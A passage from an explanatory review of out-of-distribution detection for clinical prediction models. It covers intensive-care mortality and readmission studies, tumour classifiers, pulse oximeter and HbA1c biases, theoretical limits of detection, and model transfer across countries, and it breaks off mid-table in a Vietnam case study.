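Ulmer and colleagues used two American intensive-care databases: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the country. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. For each of 14 variables, such as heart rate and blood pH, the researchers calculated six statistics, including the maximum and the number of readings, over seven periods, which gave the models 588 input features.

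Most of the detectors they tested relied on the uncertainty of neural networks, for example the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. They compared these with two methods that use only the inputs: an autoencoder, which scores each input by its reconstruction error, and probabilistic PCA, which models the data as a Gaussian distribution spread mainly along a few directions.

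Ulmer and colleagues imitated corrupted data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the networks became more confident as the values became more extreme, so their AUROC for detecting the corruption fell well below 0.5. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA did much better.

The researchers then left whole groups of patients out of training, including women, emergency admissions and patients with epilepsy, and tested whether the detectors could identify them as out-of-distribution. The detectors did this well only for newborns, for whom about 70% of features differed significantly from those of the training patients. But 64% of features also differed for elective admissions, which even the autoencoder and probabilistic PCA couldn't reliably identify. As in the earlier example of a blood test at two hospitals, a clear difference in averages can be almost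 undetectable in individual patients.

A warning would have been valuable for newborns, because six of the eight mortality models ranked their risk of death worse than guessing would, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.38. A warning would also have helped with emergency admissions, but the detectors were barely better than chance at recognising them. Most of the networks had a mortality AUROC of about 0.74 for these patients, compared with about 0.85 when they were trained and tested on the full mix. Some of that drop may reflect a shortage of training data, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the stays and the models were trained on the remaining 13%.

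Ulmer and colleagues found the opposite when they used each database as the unfamiliar data for the other. The two sets of patients hardly overlapped when plotted together, and the autoencoder and probabilistic PCA were the best at telling them apart. Yet most networks trained on one database predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly higher than on the database they were trained on. A detector that flagged every patient from the other database would have warned clinicians about predictions that ranked patients by risk of death as well as usual.

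### Choosing which patients should set off a flag

Zadorozhny and colleagues proposed a way for hospitals to build such tests from their own records. Developers usually exclude some patients from a model's training data, such as children or people receiving a certain treatment, and can use these patients as unfamiliar cases. If too few patients were excluded, developers can withhold another group from training, such as everyone with a particular disease.

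The test at Amsterdam UMC used 15,753 intensive-care patients, 56 features and six detectors. The detectors were intended for use with a model that predicts death or readmission within a week of leaving intensive care, so one reference set contained patients on their last day there. Five of the six detectors detected patients more easily the further they were from discharge. The best detector, a normalising flow (the type of generative model that includes Glow), almost perfectly separated patients four to five days before discharge from those on their last day.

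The flow also detected patients on norepinephrine or enoximone, drugs that support the circulation, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. For patients with confirmed or suspected Covid-19, its AUROC was over 0.90, while probabilistic PCA, the autoencoder and a related variational autoencoder had AUROCs above 0.70.

These scores are much higher than those of Ulmer and colleagues, probably because the groups were easier to detect. Someone who needs drugs to maintain their blood pressure is plainly sicker than someone about to leave intensive care. The Covid-19 records also came from a separate national collection, so the flow may partly have detected differences in how staff recorded the data. Zadorozhny and colleagues compared detectors but did not check whether a model's predictions were worse for the patients the detectors flagged.

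Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn about rare outcomes. Only 4.9% of the patients died or were readmitted, so a detector might learn too little about them and flag them as unfamiliar, even though they are the patients the model is supposed to find. A separate detector for each outcome would not help, because nobody knows a new patient's outcome when the model makes its prediction. The researchers recommend monitoring the scores of the rarer group.

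To find out why a detector flagged a patient, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a score into contributions from each feature. Clinicians can then check whether the most extreme patients are unusual for a medically sensible reason or because of a typing error. Computing these explanations slows the detector down. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA were almost 30 times faster than the other methods, both at scoring a patient and at explaining the score.

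### Obvious and subtle differences

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, testing 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. Seven detectors modelled the records directly. The other 17 used the outputs or inner layers of a network that predicts death in hospital, and the researchers tested these with three types of network.

For far OOD data, they used one database as the reference and the other as the unfamiliar data. For near OOD data, they split a single database. The reference patients were those over 70, those recorded as Caucasian, or those whose first unit was the cardiac and vascular intensive-care unit, and all other patients were treated as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for five detectors, and the last three use a residual network (ResNet).

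| Detector | The other database (reference eICU / MIMIC-IV) | Other ethnic groups (eICU) | Other first unit (MIMIC-IV) | Aged 70 or under (eICU / MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Normalising flow | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
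| Softmax confidence | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.54 |

Several methods told the two databases apart almost perfectly, but none reliably identified younger patients or those from other ethnic groups. When the reference patients came from the cardiac and vascular unit, the flow usually gave patients from other units lower scores than the reference patients (AUROC 0.32), although Zadorozhny and colleagues had suggested that flows might not fail on patient records as they do on images.

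A low AUROC in these tests is not always a problem. A 65-year-old and a 75-year-old in intensive care can have the same heart rate, blood pressure and blood results, and a model may predict equally well for both. But a detector ought to catch errors like a misplaced decimal point, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues simulated by multiplying single features by 10. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV. As in the calculation with 768 features, an error in one feature out of hundreds has little effect on the total distance. Even with a factor of 1,000, no detector exceeded 0.92, perhaps partly because values of zero did not change.

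With the ResNet, softmax confidence again got worse as the values became more extreme. On eICU, its AUROC fell from 0.49 to 0.17 as the factor rose from 10 to 1,000. With a transformer, a network that weighs the relations between input features, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.71 over the same range. But a transformer trained on a simple two-dimensional example still became more confident in some directions away from its training data, so switching to a transformer reduces the problem but does not remove it.

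*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) proposes a correction for detectors misled by this overconfidence. It proves that one kind of overconfidence requires extreme values in the network's last hidden layer. The method sets a limit τ for those values, measures how far each value a_j exceeds it, and combines the excesses into a single number:

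g(x) = √(Σ max(a_j − τ, 0)²)

For example, if τ is 5 and the layer's values are 2, 9 and 7, the excesses are 0, 4 and 2, and g is √20, or about 4.5. The detector adds g to its usual score, so an input that produces extreme values is rated less familiar. Setting τ to the highest value seen in a set of ordinary patients is risky, since a single outlier could make the limit too high to be useful. The correction can't help detect subtle differences when no value exceeds τ, because g is then 0.

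In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, which includes this method and the benchmark, Azizmalayeri (2026) also found that predictions were less accurate for OOD patients in two applications, intensive-care benchmarking and predicting falls. Both results support using distance as a warning, at least on average across a group of patients.

In intensive-care benchmarking, auditors compare the number of deaths in a unit with the number a model predicted for its patients. Suppose a unit treats 900 familiar patients, of whom 80 die, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of whom 20 die. The model correctly predicts 80 deaths in the familiar group but predicts only 10 in the unfamiliar group. The unit then has 100 deaths against 90 predicted. With 11% more deaths than predicted, it appears to perform worse than expected, even if its care is no worse than elsewhere. Errors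 in predicting falls can also direct preventive care to the wrong patients.

Azizmalayeri also proposes identifying OOD patients when testing a model at a new hospital. Without this step, the average accuracy could hide poor predictions for a minority of unfamiliar patients, or make a model look bad because the test included many patients it was never meant for.

### Tumours missing from the training data

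Laboratory classifiers face a more clear-cut problem when a sample belongs to none of the types they were trained on. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, tested detectors for tumour classifiers based on DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. One classifier used 1,086 sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue) from 65 classes, and the other used 2,801 brain tumours from 91 classes. Each network compressed measurements from up to 408,000 DNA sites into an embedding, and 50,000 sites with 500 embedding features generally worked best.

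The paper's preferred detector represents each class by a single direction in the embedding space and flags a sample whose embedding points away from all of them. With sarcomas as the reference and brain tumours as the unfamiliar samples, its AUROC was 0.976, and that of nearest neighbours was 0.974. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, but how much worse is unclear because the paper gives its AUROC as 0.61 in the text and 0.91 in a table. With brain tumours as the reference, the preferred detector scored 0.957 and nearest neighbours 0.951.

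Part of this success might reflect a difference in equipment, since the laboratories measured the two collections on different versions of the array. Six tumour classes occur in both collections, which allows a partial check. Alom and colleagues report that 72 samples from these shared classes correctly received low scores. However, samples of the shared classes from the brain tumour collection scored significantly higher on average than the sarcomas used for training, which suggests that the detector also responded to some difference between the collections.

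A more clinically relevant test used 33 patient samples that a deployed classifier had misclassified, all from tumour types absent from its training data. Its confidence was above 0.9 for 14 of them, so a clinician would have had little reason to doubt the answer. The preferred detector separated the 33 samples from familiar sarcomas with an average AUROC of 0.976. A warning from the detector could prompt a specialist to review the tissue or order another molecular test. Because all 33 samples came from unfamiliar tumour types, the test could not show whether the detector would catch errors on familiar ones.

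### Readmission in three Dutch hospitals

Dam and colleagues compared distance scores with the accuracy of Pacmed Critical, a commercial model already in clinical use. The model helps doctors decide when to discharge patients from intensive care by estimating their risk of death or readmission within seven days. The study included 44,837 patients: 19,417 from OLVG in Amsterdam, 10,092 from Maasstad Ziekenhuis in Rotterdam and 15,328 from Amsterdam UMC. Independent replication would be valuable because Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties from Pacmed, and people from the company also worked on the studies by Ulmer, Zadorozhny and Azizmalayeri and their colleagues.

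The researchers trained one prediction model for each hospital and one on the pooled patients of OLVG and Maasstad. The models were sets of decision trees, which have no embedding to measure. The researchers therefore trained a separate autoencoder on each of the same four sets of patients and used its reconstruction error as the distance score. They first took logarithms of skewed laboratory values, because autoencoders are sensitive to extreme values.

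Which patients looked unfamiliar depended on the hospital that supplied the reference set. For OLVG's patients, the scores from its own autoencoder and from Maasstad's had a correlation of only 0.48. About half of OLVG's intensive-care patients had undergone cardiac surgery, which Maasstad doesn't perform. Excluding these patients raised the correlation to 0.87.

On patients at Amsterdam UMC, the hospital's own model had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.697 for Maasstad's model, 0.705 for OLVG's and 0.711 for the pooled model. Dam and colleagues then grouped patients by their scores from the pooled autoencoder. The Amsterdam UMC model was less accurate for patients with higher scores, while the pooled model and those from the other two hospitals had lower but fairly constant accuracy.

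The theory behind distance scores predicts nearly the opposite. The pooled model and the pooled autoencoder were trained on the same patients, so a high score should have indicated errors by the pooled model in particular. Instead, performance declined in the model trained on a different hospital's patients. Without cardiac surgery patients, all the models performed similarly across the scores, so the decline may have had more to do with where those patients fell on the scale than with unfamiliarity itself.

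The score behaved as intended for every model only above the 99th percentile, where all the models became less accurate by similar amounts. Dam and colleagues suggest that a high score could alert clinicians to interpret a prediction cautiously or disregard it. But a warning at this level would apply to few patients. One per cent of the patients at Amsterdam UMC is about 153, and at the hospital's average rate of 5.9%, about nine of them would die or be readmitted. With so few deaths and readmissions, any estimate of accuracy in this group is imprecise.

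Errors were much larger among ordinary cardiac surgery patients. The table compares the average predicted risk of death or readmission at Amsterdam UMC with the actual rate.

| Source of the risk | Cardiac surgery patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Maasstad model | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| OLVG model | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Pooled model | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Amsterdam UMC model | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Actual outcomes | 2.2% | 9.2% |

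The OLVG model overestimated the risk of death or readmission for cardiac surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC almost fourfold, predicting 85 cases per 1,000 patients where 22 occurred. The Maasstad model overestimated it by less, although Maasstad treats no cardiac surgery patients and OLVG treats many. At OLVG itself, the OLVG model predicted 4.7%, and the actual figure was 4.3%.

The OLVG model ranked the cardiac surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC nearly as well as the local model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.773. Its overall AUROC was lower because it overestimated their risk so much that many of them ranked above other patients at higher risk.

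Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in care may explain the error. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery, and hospitals follow strict local protocols for admitting cardiac surgery patients to intensive care and discharging them. Two patients with the same blood results and vital signs could therefore have different risks at the two hospitals. The hospitals' electronic records did not capture such organisational differences, so a distance calculated from those records could not measure them.

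## Why a familiar-looking patient can still get a wrong prediction

A distance score depends only on the patient's data, so two patients with identical data get identical scores, even if those data indicate a high risk at one hospital and a low risk at another. The cardiac surgery patients in Amsterdam may be an example, but a simpler case shows how large the error can be.

### One X-ray finding, two risks

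Suppose a certain shadow appears on the chest X-rays of 50% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it. Its likelihood ratio is 50/5 = 10, so finding the shadow multiplies the odds of disease by 10. The resulting risk depends on how common the disease is among the patients who have X-rays.

| | Community clinic | Specialist hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of the disease | 1% | 10% |
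| Odds before the X-ray | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds after finding the shadow | 10 to 99 | 10 to 9 |
| Risk after finding the shadow | 9% | 53% |
| Share of all X-rays with the shadow | 5.5% | 9.5% |

A model trained at the specialist hospital correctly learns to give patients with the shadow a 53% risk of the disease. It still gives 53% at the clinic, where only 9 of every 100 patients with the shadow have the disease. The prediction would be wrong even if an X-ray from the clinic matched a training X-ray pixel for pixel. Changing the distance threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that flags this X-ray at the clinic also flags the identical one at the hospital, where the prediction is right.

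A population distance might detect that the shadow is more common at the hospital. With 1,000 X-rays from each site, the gap between 5.5% and 9.5% is about 3.5 times its standard error. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the risk has risen or fallen. A patient with the shadow is at higher risk if the shadow is more common because more people have the disease, but at lower risk if it is more common because more people have harmless scars that look like it. The odds correction from the earlier sepsis example would fix the prediction, but it requires the local prevalence, which can't be read from a single X-ray.

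### Pulse oximeters

The same measurement can also mean different things in different people. A pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on the finger, estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, skin pigment probably changes the relation between the light and the oxygen level. An arterial blood sample is more accurate, but taking one is painful and slow.

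In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples in adults receiving extra oxygen. They used 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients in Michigan, and 37,308 pairs from a second group of patients at many hospitals (Physician's Weekly, 2021). When the oximeter showed 92% to 96% in the Michigan group, the blood sample showed less than 88%, a dangerously low level, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In the second group, the shares were 17.0% (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 23.3) and 6.2% (5.4 to 7.1) (JournalFeed, *Are Pulse Oximeters Inaccurate in Black Patients?*). These are shares of measurements (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020), so one patient can count several times.

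For a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, an oximeter reading of 93% therefore indicates a different risk depending on the patient's skin tone. A distance score can't detect this, and the oximeter's error can make the patient look more typical. Suppose oxygen readings in the reference set have a mean of 96% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A patient whose true level is 87% is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the oximeter shows 93%, the distance falls to 1.5 standard deviations, and the detector would not normally flag the patient, who urgently needs oxygen.

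Estimates of how much pulse oximeter accuracy differs between Black and White patients vary. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises one study of patients during surgery and puts the average error at +0.6 percentage points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients. The averages are close, but the errors varied more for Black patients (a standard deviation of 9.1 points, compared with 6.3), so large errors were more common. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from White children.

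By contrast, Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, found average errors of only −0.20 points in Black volunteers and −0.05 in White volunteers. Both researchers work for Masimo, which makes the oximeter they tested. Their 75 volunteers were healthy, whereas hospital patients often have poor circulation, which also affects the readings. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence to say how much harm results.

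Checking the oximeter once against a blood sample only partly solves the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans outside intensive care, found that a recent match between the oximeter and a blood sample gave some reassurance about later normal oximeter readings in White patients, but less in Black patients.

If the record included a measurement of skin pigment, a model could learn how to interpret the oximeter for each patient. A detector could also flag a patient whose skin was darker than almost anyone's in the reference set. Concept shift in the recorded data can therefore be covariate shift in an unrecorded variable. Fixing this requires recording the variable, because no distance formula can recover a missing measurement.

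### HbA1c and sickle cell trait

HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin in the blood that has glucose attached to it. Red blood cells live for about 120 days, so HbA1c reflects blood sugar over the past few months, which is why doctors use it to diagnose diabetes. The test can read too low in people with sickle cell trait. *The Sickle Effect* (Gordon, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes the trait as a mutation in one of a person's two copies of a haemoglobin gene. It is usually harmless, and many carriers don't know they have it.

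*Influence of hemoglobinopathies and glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on diagnosis of diabetes* tested 431 adults in north-western Tanzania, of whom 110 had the trait. After adjustment for other factors, people with the trait were 85% less likely to get a diagnosis of diabetes or prediabetes from HbA1c than from a glucose tolerance test, which directly measures blood sugar after a sweet drink. Most participants (71%) had HIV, so the figure may differ in other groups.

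The error may also depend on the laboratory's equipment. Sickle haemoglobin interferes with some methods of measuring HbA1c. *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait*, a 2026 case report, points out that HbA1c should otherwise be accurate in people with the trait, because their red cells usually live a normal length of time. The same blood could therefore give a correct value on one machine and a misleading one on another, with both values looking ordinary. Testing everyone for the trait would not solve the whole problem. Briker, Aduwo and colleagues (2019), in *A1C Underperforms as a Diagnostic Test in Africans*, report that HbA1c performed poorly in African immigrants to the United States, even in those without anaemia or a haemoglobin disorder.

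Sometimes a second test reveals the error. *Diagnostic Limitations of Hemoglobin A1c in the Setting of Compound Hemoglobinopathy* describes a 63-year-old woman who arrived at an emergency department with a blood glucose of 609 milligrams per decilitre, about six times the normal level, but a normal HbA1c of 4.8%. She had sickle cell disease, which is more serious than the trait, and another inherited blood disorder. A detector that considered both tests would have rated the combination as extremely unusual, as with the high creatinine and low urea in the kidney example. The mismatch would have been much harder to detect at her earlier visits, when her fasting glucose was only slightly raised, between 108 and 144.

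### What an embedding leaves out

Recording more about patients helps only if the network's embedding retains that information. Two patients who differ in some important way can have the same embedding, and then every distance calculated from it is the same for both. If the embedding comes from the last hidden layer, they also get the same prediction, because the output layer uses only the embedding. The prediction may be right for one patient and wrong for the other, and no calculation on the embedding can show which.

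Li and colleagues measured how much information is lost in this way. For each combination of four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar photographs, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings. This gave the oracle a large advantage over a real detector, which never has the unfamiliar examples, but the oracle still made errors on the difficult sets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong. A more complex classifier might separate some embeddings that a linear one can't, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer has lost, as Anthony and Kamnitsas found with pacemakers.

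Irrelevant features were a second source of error. Li and colleagues used PCA to reduce the embeddings to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best on the unfamiliar photographs. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar photographs made detection worse on the other two. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no unfamiliar examples, brought little or no improvement for the vision transformers.

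Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on a classifier can't reliably answer whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures only whether the network's features are atypical, which is a different question. The researchers tested the usual remedies and found problems with each:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection of most new classes. However, it reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. A hospital that did this to catch unknown diseases might get worse readings from a new scanner.
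- Adding an "other" class worked only for things similar to the examples in it. After training on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", a network could recognise bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
- The disagreement among plausible versions of a model shrinks as the training data grow, whether or not unfamiliar patients have become any rarer.
- Larger networks with more pretraining data did better, but very slowly. Even with the largest one, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on the hardest set.

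Some of the gain from pretraining may also come from overlap between the pretraining data and the test images. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" photographs came. A hospital using a public encoder should expect less improvement on diseases absent from the encoder's pretraining data.

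Even a perfect description of the familiar patients would not be enough to choose the best detector, because the choice also depends on what the unfamiliar patients will be like, which can't be learned from the reference set. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking values by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them from lowest to highest gives 0.92, because the unfamiliar values tend to be higher. But if the unfamiliar values instead have a mean of −2, the second ranking's AUROC falls to 0.08, while the first stays at 0.86.

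### Unfamiliar patients with correct predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a different objection. Even a detector that identified every unfamiliar input would, they argue, be solving the wrong problem. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its prediction is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its prediction f(x) matches the right answer Ω(x). A perfect safety monitor would flag every input outside this set and no others. The scope depends on the model, so retraining can change which patients need a flag, even if the training data stay the same.

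In one example, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes classified 94% of the original photographs correctly, 80% after researchers doubled the brightness, 55% at three times the brightness and 38% at four times. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. A detector that flagged every photograph at double brightness would raise a false alarm four times out of five.

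A patient with extreme results can be far from the training data and still have an obvious prognosis. Someone with a heart rate of 190 and very low blood pressure is far from most reference sets, but a model that predicts a high risk of death is probably right. If the hospital's software hides every prediction flagged as far from the data, clinicians won't see this prediction.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which photographs were unfamiliar. They tested 54 combinations, pairing 27 sets of unfamiliar photographs with two types of network. When the unfamiliar photographs showed new classes, every flag was correct because the network had no right answer to give. But in most of these tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar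 photographs. When the unfamiliar photographs were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and many of its flags were false alarms.

The 7% figure would probably be much higher in a hospital, where unfamiliar patients are less common than in these tests. For example, a model might be wrong about 6.3% of the familiar patients and all of the unfamiliar ones in a group of 10,000.

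| Share of unfamiliar patients | Errors on unfamiliar patients | Errors on familiar patients | Errors a perfect OOD detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 315 | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 624 | 14% |

A hospital can also choose the wrong detector if it ranks them by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including Outside-the-Box, which flags any input whose embedding falls outside boxes drawn around the training cases. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but another detector caught more of the unfamiliar photographs.

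Detection also improved when the reference set excluded training cases that the model gets wrong. For Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision, the share of flags that were correct, stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but a hospital with confirmed diagnoses could get it with very little extra work.

Engineers working on camera-based aircraft landing have adopted this definition. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the features its predictions normally rely on, and discarding the prediction if they are missing. A similar check on a chest X-ray model might catch a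 diagnosis of pneumonia that rested on a hospital's label in the corner of the film. It could not catch the error in the prevalence example, because the shadow the model relies on there is actually present.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

These failures might seem to call for more training data or a cleverer algorithm. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), proved that neither is always enough. They start from the error rate of a detector h:

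R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is the share of familiar patients the detector wrongly flags, R_out is the share of unfamiliar patients it wrongly accepts, and α is the share of all patients who are unfamiliar. The full version of R_in also counts wrong diagnoses of familiar patients. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, using only familiar patients, gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error rate as the number of those patients grows. The same algorithm must do this in every situation that might occur, because nobody knows in advance which one will.

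When the data of familiar and unfamiliar patients overlap, an algorithm cannot always learn from the training data which patients to flag. Suppose 10% of each group have data that also occur in the other group. If 10% of all patients are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts these shared cases and is wrong for 1% of all patients. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule flags the shared cases and is again wrong for 1%, whereas accepting them would be wrong for 9%. The training data are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can choose the best rule in both, however much training data it has.

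In the extreme case, pure concept shift, the inputs at the new hospital have exactly the same distribution as the training inputs, so every score based on the input alone has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the hospitals apart.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. For example, if a reference set contains patients aged 40, 41 and 43, a patient aged 42 might belong to the training population and be missing only by chance, or might belong to a group that training excluded. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUROC, so the problem remains when researchers rank patients instead of choosing a threshold.

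*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer. It confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is not enough to make detection learnable, but proves that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar case is more than some fixed distance τ from every possible familiar case. The proposed method accepts any input that could not be unfamiliar given the training cases. Under this distance condition, it accepts every input within τ of a training case and flags the rest, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

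The guarantee may need an enormous reference set, because every familiar kind of patient must have a close neighbour in it. If each feature has two ranges, 20 independent features give more than a million combinations. Real patients fill far fewer, since their features are correlated. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties like this.

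The theory agrees well with the tests on medical images, where an abdominal scan sent to a lung program was easy to detect and a chest scan with an unfamiliar disease was harder. However, the theorems are about worst cases. "Not learnable" means no algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best possible in every situation, but a detector without that guarantee may still be useful in a particular hospital.

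### What better embeddings could fix

Even if all these arguments hold, there is still a case for running a distance score, because it can catch gross errors such as swapped units, misplaced scans and corrupted files. It doesn't need outcomes or labelled errors, so a hospital can use it from the first day. Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style.

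Defenders also recommend using distance alongside other signals, which is sensible if the signals contain different information. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on photographs of textures, but had no clear advantage on the other two sets. Both scores came from the same embedding, so neither could recover information the embedding had lost. An arterial blood sample, a glucose test or the local rate of disease adds information that the model's input lacks.

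Better embeddings would help with some of the limits and make no difference to others.

| Why the distance misleads | Could a better embedding fix it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding omits a visible feature, such as a pacemaker | Yes, if the new embedding keeps it | Measuring distance at several layers |
| Irrelevant features hide the relevant ones | Partly | Examples of the unfamiliar patients to expect |
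| The same reading means different things in different people | No, unless the input contains the cause | Recording the cause or adding a second test |
| The disease is more or less common than in training | No | The local prevalence |
| The model is wrong about ordinary patients | No | A score trained to predict errors |
| The model is right about unusual patients | No | Checking flagged predictions against outcomes |

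An embedding that keeps more detail can also cause more false alarms. Besides the pacemaker, it encodes differences in the scanner, the hospital's label and the position of the patient's arms, most of which have no effect on whether the prediction is right. Finding out which differences matter for the model in use still requires data from patients whose outcomes are known.

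## Using a model in countries its training data barely covered

Hospitals in poorer countries often have few digital records of patients with known outcomes, which they would need to check an imported model. A distance score seems well suited to these hospitals because it needs only the new patient's data and the developer's reference set. Several clinical models have already moved between countries, and their results give some idea of whether a distance score would have helped.

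### Who is in the data

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, searched the medical literature up to January 2024 for studies of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Automated filters reduced 296,499 articles on AI to 510. The researchers dropped 339 of these for lacking information on the patients or on the model's performance, which left 171 studies covering 209,772 patients.

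High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient cohorts, upper-middle-income countries 32.9%, and lower-middle-income countries 4.9%, or about eight studies. No cohorts came from low-income countries. China accounted for 47 studies and the United States for 31. Within those two countries, most patients came from wealthy regions or cities, so a villager in western China may be about as poorly covered as a patient abroad.

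These percentages are shares of studies, not patients, and they describe the people used to test the models rather than train them. The training data probably have a similar bias, since teams in China, the United States, South Korea and Germany developed more than half of the models. The shortage of test patients is also a problem for anyone using a detector, because without them nobody can tell whether its flags coincide with wrong predictions.

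The figures on race are rougher, because Chen and colleagues inferred race from the country when a study didn't report it. By their count, 49.1% of patients were White and 42.6% were Asian.

### Accuracy across borders and cities

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with clinicians who had judged the same cases.

| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
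| Same country or city as the model's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | .48 |
| Black and multiracial patients | 79.7% | 79.2% | .93 |

The paper labels the patients in the second row "out-of-distribution" because of where they come from, not because of a measured distance from the training data. By this definition, when a model moves from Shanghai to Beijing, the Beijing patients are out-of-distribution even if they and the scanners are nearly identical to those in Shanghai, while an extremely unusual patient in Shanghai is still in-distribution.

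The AI's advantage disappeared in the second row, but this does not show that AI and clinicians were equally accurate there. A P value of .45 means that if they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 45% of such comparisons. A nonsignificant result does not rule out a large difference, as the third row shows. Clinicians in lower-middle-income countries were 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI, a gap almost as large as the AI's 5.6-point lead in countries its training data covered well. That lead was highly significant and the deficit was not, most likely because so few studies came from lower-middle-income countries.

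Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may still be useful where resources are scarce, because their performance was "potentially non-inferior" to that of clinicians. To show non-inferiority, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, then collect enough cases to rule out a larger one.

The AI's accuracy was 8.8 points lower in the second row than in the first, but the two rows contain different models and diseases. Measuring how moving a model to another country changes its accuracy requires testing the same model in both places.

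### Two models in Vietnam

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, with a model that screens patients for Covid-19 using vital signs and blood tests. They developed it in Oxford from the records of 114,957 patients seen before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed Covid-19. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.82 on later patients in Oxford and at three other UK hospital groups. They then tested it at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi.

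| | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,820 | 1,611 |
| Share with Covid-19 | 75% | 65% |
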